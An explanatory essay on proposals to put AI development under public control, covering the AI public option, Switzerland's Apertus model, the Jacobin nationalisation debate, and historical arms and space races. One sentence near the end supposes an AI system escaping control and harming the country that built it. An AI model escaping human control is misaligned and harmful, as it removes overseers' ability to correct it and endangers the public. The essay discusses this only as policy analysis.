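Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier propose an AI Public Option. A federal or state government would pay for AI models, and public institutions would build and run them under democratic control. They take the idea from health care, where a public option is a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. Private AI companies would stay in business, but to win customers they would have to meet or exceed the "competitive baseline" set by the public model. Sanders and Schneier don't specify which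 institution would run the models, who would appoint its managers or how voters could overrule them.

A public option could slow the race or speed it up, depending on whether it takes customers mainly from the leader or the runner-up. In the earlier contest between two firms, the loser got nothing and each firm spent a quarter of the prize. If the runner-up also gets something, each firm spends a quarter of the difference between the two prizes.

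| Quality of the public model | Value of first place | Value of second place | Each firm spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public model | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| As good as last year's commercial models | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Almost as good as the best commercial model | 20 | 0 | 5 |

These values are illustrative. A free model that matched last year's commercial ones would hurt the company in second place most, so the firms would have more reason to compete for first. A public model that kept up with the best commercial ones would leave the firms little to compete for. But a public lab could probably keep up only by spending as heavily as the leaders, and it might then compete to win. In the original contest, a third lab competing for the same prize of 100 would raise total spending from 50 to about 67.

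AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) gives a related warning that adding more developers does little to challenge the companies' dominance while those companies still set the direction.

A public model could also set a baseline for things other than capability. If it came with full safety test results, hospitals and city governments could demand the same from commercial suppliers. That would push companies to be more careful without giving them a faster rival.

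### Switzerland's Apertus

Sanders and Schneier's example is Apertus, a language model released in September 2025. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Apertus* how they trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) in 1,811 languages. They left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even when it came from older collections. They also published the code, the data preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model.

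Training the larger version took over 6 million GPU hours, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The work took about three months on a public supercomputer, using up to 4,096 chips at once. If such chips rent for $2 to $3 an hour, the computing was worth $12 million to $18 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments. A data centre with 100,000 similar chips, a size that governments and cloud companies have announced, could do the same work in about two and a half days.

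The supercomputing centre's total contribution was larger, at over 10 million GPU hours according to EPFL's *Apertus*, including research on more specialised models. The ETH Board, the public body that supervises the two universities, provided further funding. Researchers made the technical decisions, and Swiss citizens had influence mainly through the government that funds these institutions.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus was the strongest open model of its size on multilingual tests. Sanders and Schneier concede that it "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they rate it far above them for transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules.

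Apertus does a few jobs that might otherwise go to commercial models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and journalists at Bajour, a Basel news outlet, use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Public AI set aside over 115,000 GPU hours, enough to run 160 chips for a month, to give people access to the model (Public AI, *With love, from Switzerland*, 2025).

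No public evidence shows that any commercial lab has changed its prices, safety tests or release dates because of Apertus. Sanders and Schneier think the project suggests how public institutions could put pressure on companies, but Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says in *Apertus 1.5*, EPFL's announcement of a newer version, that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

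Apertus fits the profit-motive objection, since a lab without shareholders built a large model and didn't try to win the race. But it had too little computing power to win. It still had some reason to hurry, and the supercomputing centre temporarily gave it extra chips to meet release deadlines. A better test is OpenAI in its nonprofit years, when it had no shareholders but hoped to be first.

### Who would decide after a takeover?

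In the summer of 2026 the socialist magazine Jacobin ran a debate about nationalising AI. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argued that AI companies had taken the collective work of humanity, so the public should own what the companies built. If the industry ever needs a taxpayer rescue, Guastella wants taxpayers to get the companies in return.

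Guastella also blames the owners for the race. The Spanish version of the article, *La IA, otro ejemplo de miles de millones públicos* (Guastella, 2026), describes them as fighting a savagely destructive competition for an unimaginable amount of wealth. Guastella argues that reformers who offer only cash payments and retraining treat AI like a hurricane, as if nobody had chosen to build it.

Guastella rejects a ban on AI development in the United States, because new firms abroad would soon replace the American ones. The same reasoning weakens the case for nationalisation as a way to end the race, since changing who owns the firms in one country doesn't remove the incentives to compete in others.

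Guastella supports the Sanders bill. Another contributor, in Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, sees a strong case for going beyond a 50% stake. If the government owned the labs outright, it could appoint their managers and decide how fast they develop AI, but it might not use that power well. After the 2008 financial crisis, the government owned 61% of General Motors, and Guastella complains that the public received no dividends or share of the profits.

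*the left should start taking ai capabilities seriously*, an essay aimed at left-wing organisers, points to another limit of nationalisation. It looks appealing if AI becomes dangerous because competitors can't agree to slow down, but a public lab could make the same technical mistakes as a private one.

A Jacobin contributor who wants to democratise AI argues that the people it affects should make decisions about it, rather than executives, engineers, shareholders or elected officials. The first step would be to identify those people and how deeply AI affects them. Workers whose jobs are at risk may have the largest stake.

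This principle is easiest to apply to particular uses of AI. For example, nurses and patients could decide whether a hospital should let a model write discharge notes. The principle is harder to apply to decisions about how fast to train the next model, because a disaster could affect everyone, including people in other countries. Cecilia Rikap, another participant in the debate, wants "international, democratic control" through new public institutions. She argues that American nationalisation would do a further injustice to the rest of the world, whose data also went into the models.

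Peter Dorman, also writing in Jacobin, prefers purpose trusts, which would own AI companies and put stated public aims ahead of profit. Different trusts could have different aims. Dorman doubts that outside regulators can keep up with AI, and sees public ownership as an advantage because the government could require companies to publish relevant information in real time. That might also help slow the race, since rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model find it easier to hold back when they can see what the others are doing.

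Under these proposals, different people would decide how fast to develop AI:

| Proposal | Who would set the pace | Which labs could still race |
|---|---|---|
| AI public option | Public institutions for their own models, companies for theirs | All of them, plus the public lab |
| Full nationalisation | Managers appointed by the government | Foreign labs and the nationalised ones |
| Control by affected people | Workers and others whose lives AI changes | Any labs outside their control |
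| International control | New public institutions shared by several countries | Labs in countries that stayed out |
| Purpose trusts | Trustees bound by a stated aim | The trusts, against one another |

Purpose trusts are the clearest example of how AI developers could keep competing without a profit motive. Trustees who believed their own aim was best for humanity would have a reason to try to build advanced AI before others, as OpenAI's founders did.

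### Races between governments

Governments have run expensive and dangerous races with no investors to satisfy. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued while the war went on. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the project's main plutonium plant and charged only its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

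The Soviet Union, which had no private arms companies, tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. That autumn, a committee of American scientists advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on it to proceed in January 1950, largely because he feared the Soviets would build one first. The American stockpile eventually peaked at more than 31,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet stockpile at roughly 40,000.

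Communist states could also be each other's nuclear rivals. China tested its first bomb in 1964, after the Soviet Union withdrew its help, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969.

In the space race, prestige mattered more than money. President Kennedy, who wanted to beat the Soviets to the Moon, told the head of NASA in 1962, "I'm not that interested in space". In April 1967, Soviet officials launched the Soyuz 1 spacecraft even though all its uncrewed tests had gone badly, and the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes failed.

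The American side also offers a more hopeful example. Three months before Komarov's death, a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA waited more than 20 months before it launched a crew, and still reached the Moon first. A government in a race can pause for a long time without losing if its lead is large enough or its rival has problems too.

These cases show that a race like this can happen without a profit motive, but profit may still matter in AI because a race can have more than one cause.

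The biggest difference is who pays. Governments earned nothing from bombs and Moon landings, so taxpayers covered the cost. Guastella cites a Bloomberg report that financiers plan to put about $700 billion into AI in 2026. That is about a tenth of the US government's annual spending, while NASA's budget peaked at a little over 4% of it. Without the hope of profit, a government might race with much less money. The objection could therefore be right about the speed of the AI race even if it is wrong about why countries compete.

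An AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it, whereas building more nuclear weapons mainly threatened a country's enemy. That should make governments more cautious about AI than they were about nuclear weapons, if they believe the danger is real. An AI agreement could be harder to verify, though, because other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away but may not notice a training run.

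### Do governments race for their companies?

Workers' Voice (2026), a socialist publication, responds to the historical cases by arguing that no government under capitalism is fully separate from the capitalist class. It says that people move between jobs as chief executives and legislators, and that companies gain influence through campaign money. On this view, the American government competes with China partly on behalf of American firms.

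The AI Now Institute adds that the industry's supporters liken its plans to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, which makes limits on the companies look unpatriotic. Phenomenal World (2025) describes how the Biden administration used rivalry with China to win support for expensive industrial policy after its social programme failed in Congress. Politicians may therefore exaggerate a rivalry to help them spend money on industry.

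This explains some of what Washington does, but not why the Soviet Union raced. A defender could answer that the Soviets were responding to a capitalist power, but the nuclear rivalry between China and the Soviet Union is harder to explain that way.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases in which companies and the state want different things. American limits on chip sales to China are a partial example. They reduced American chipmakers' sales in a huge market, so a government that served only those companies would not have imposed them. But the limits also held back Chinese competitors of the American AI labs, so they fit both explanations.

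A verifiable agreement with China to slow AI development would be a better test of a government's motives if it cost American labs a great deal of money. The government should accept it if it mainly feared China and refuse if it mainly served its companies. Cabinet papers and lobbying records could also show whether officials acted after a rival's breakthrough or after a request from industry.

Nationalising the labs would also help show whether profit or national rivalry drives the pace of AI development, if the government kept their budgets the same. If development slowed while Chinese labs carried on as before, profit had probably been driving much of it. If the pace stayed the same, national rivalry would be the better explanation. A takeover that also cut the budgets would show little, because less money would slow a lab whatever its motives.

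### Another competitor or a common owner

A public lab like the one Sanders and Schneier propose would leave every private lab free to race. A government that owned all the American labs could stop them from racing each other, and none would have to fear falling behind another. But it could also combine their chips and researchers to compete harder against China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), Spencer Ackerman argues that AI shouldn't be privately owned because it is a weapon of mass destruction. But governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, and that didn't prevent an arms race.

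Control of AI could remove the rivalry between nations only if it covered every country with a leading lab. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues for international cooperation on the grounds that competition between great powers becomes "suicidally reckless" if AI is as dangerous as its makers claim.

The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous part of the industry, from uranium mines to processing plants. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, but the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. An international authority for AI would face the same dispute over whether the leading country had to give up its advantage before it could check what the others were doing.
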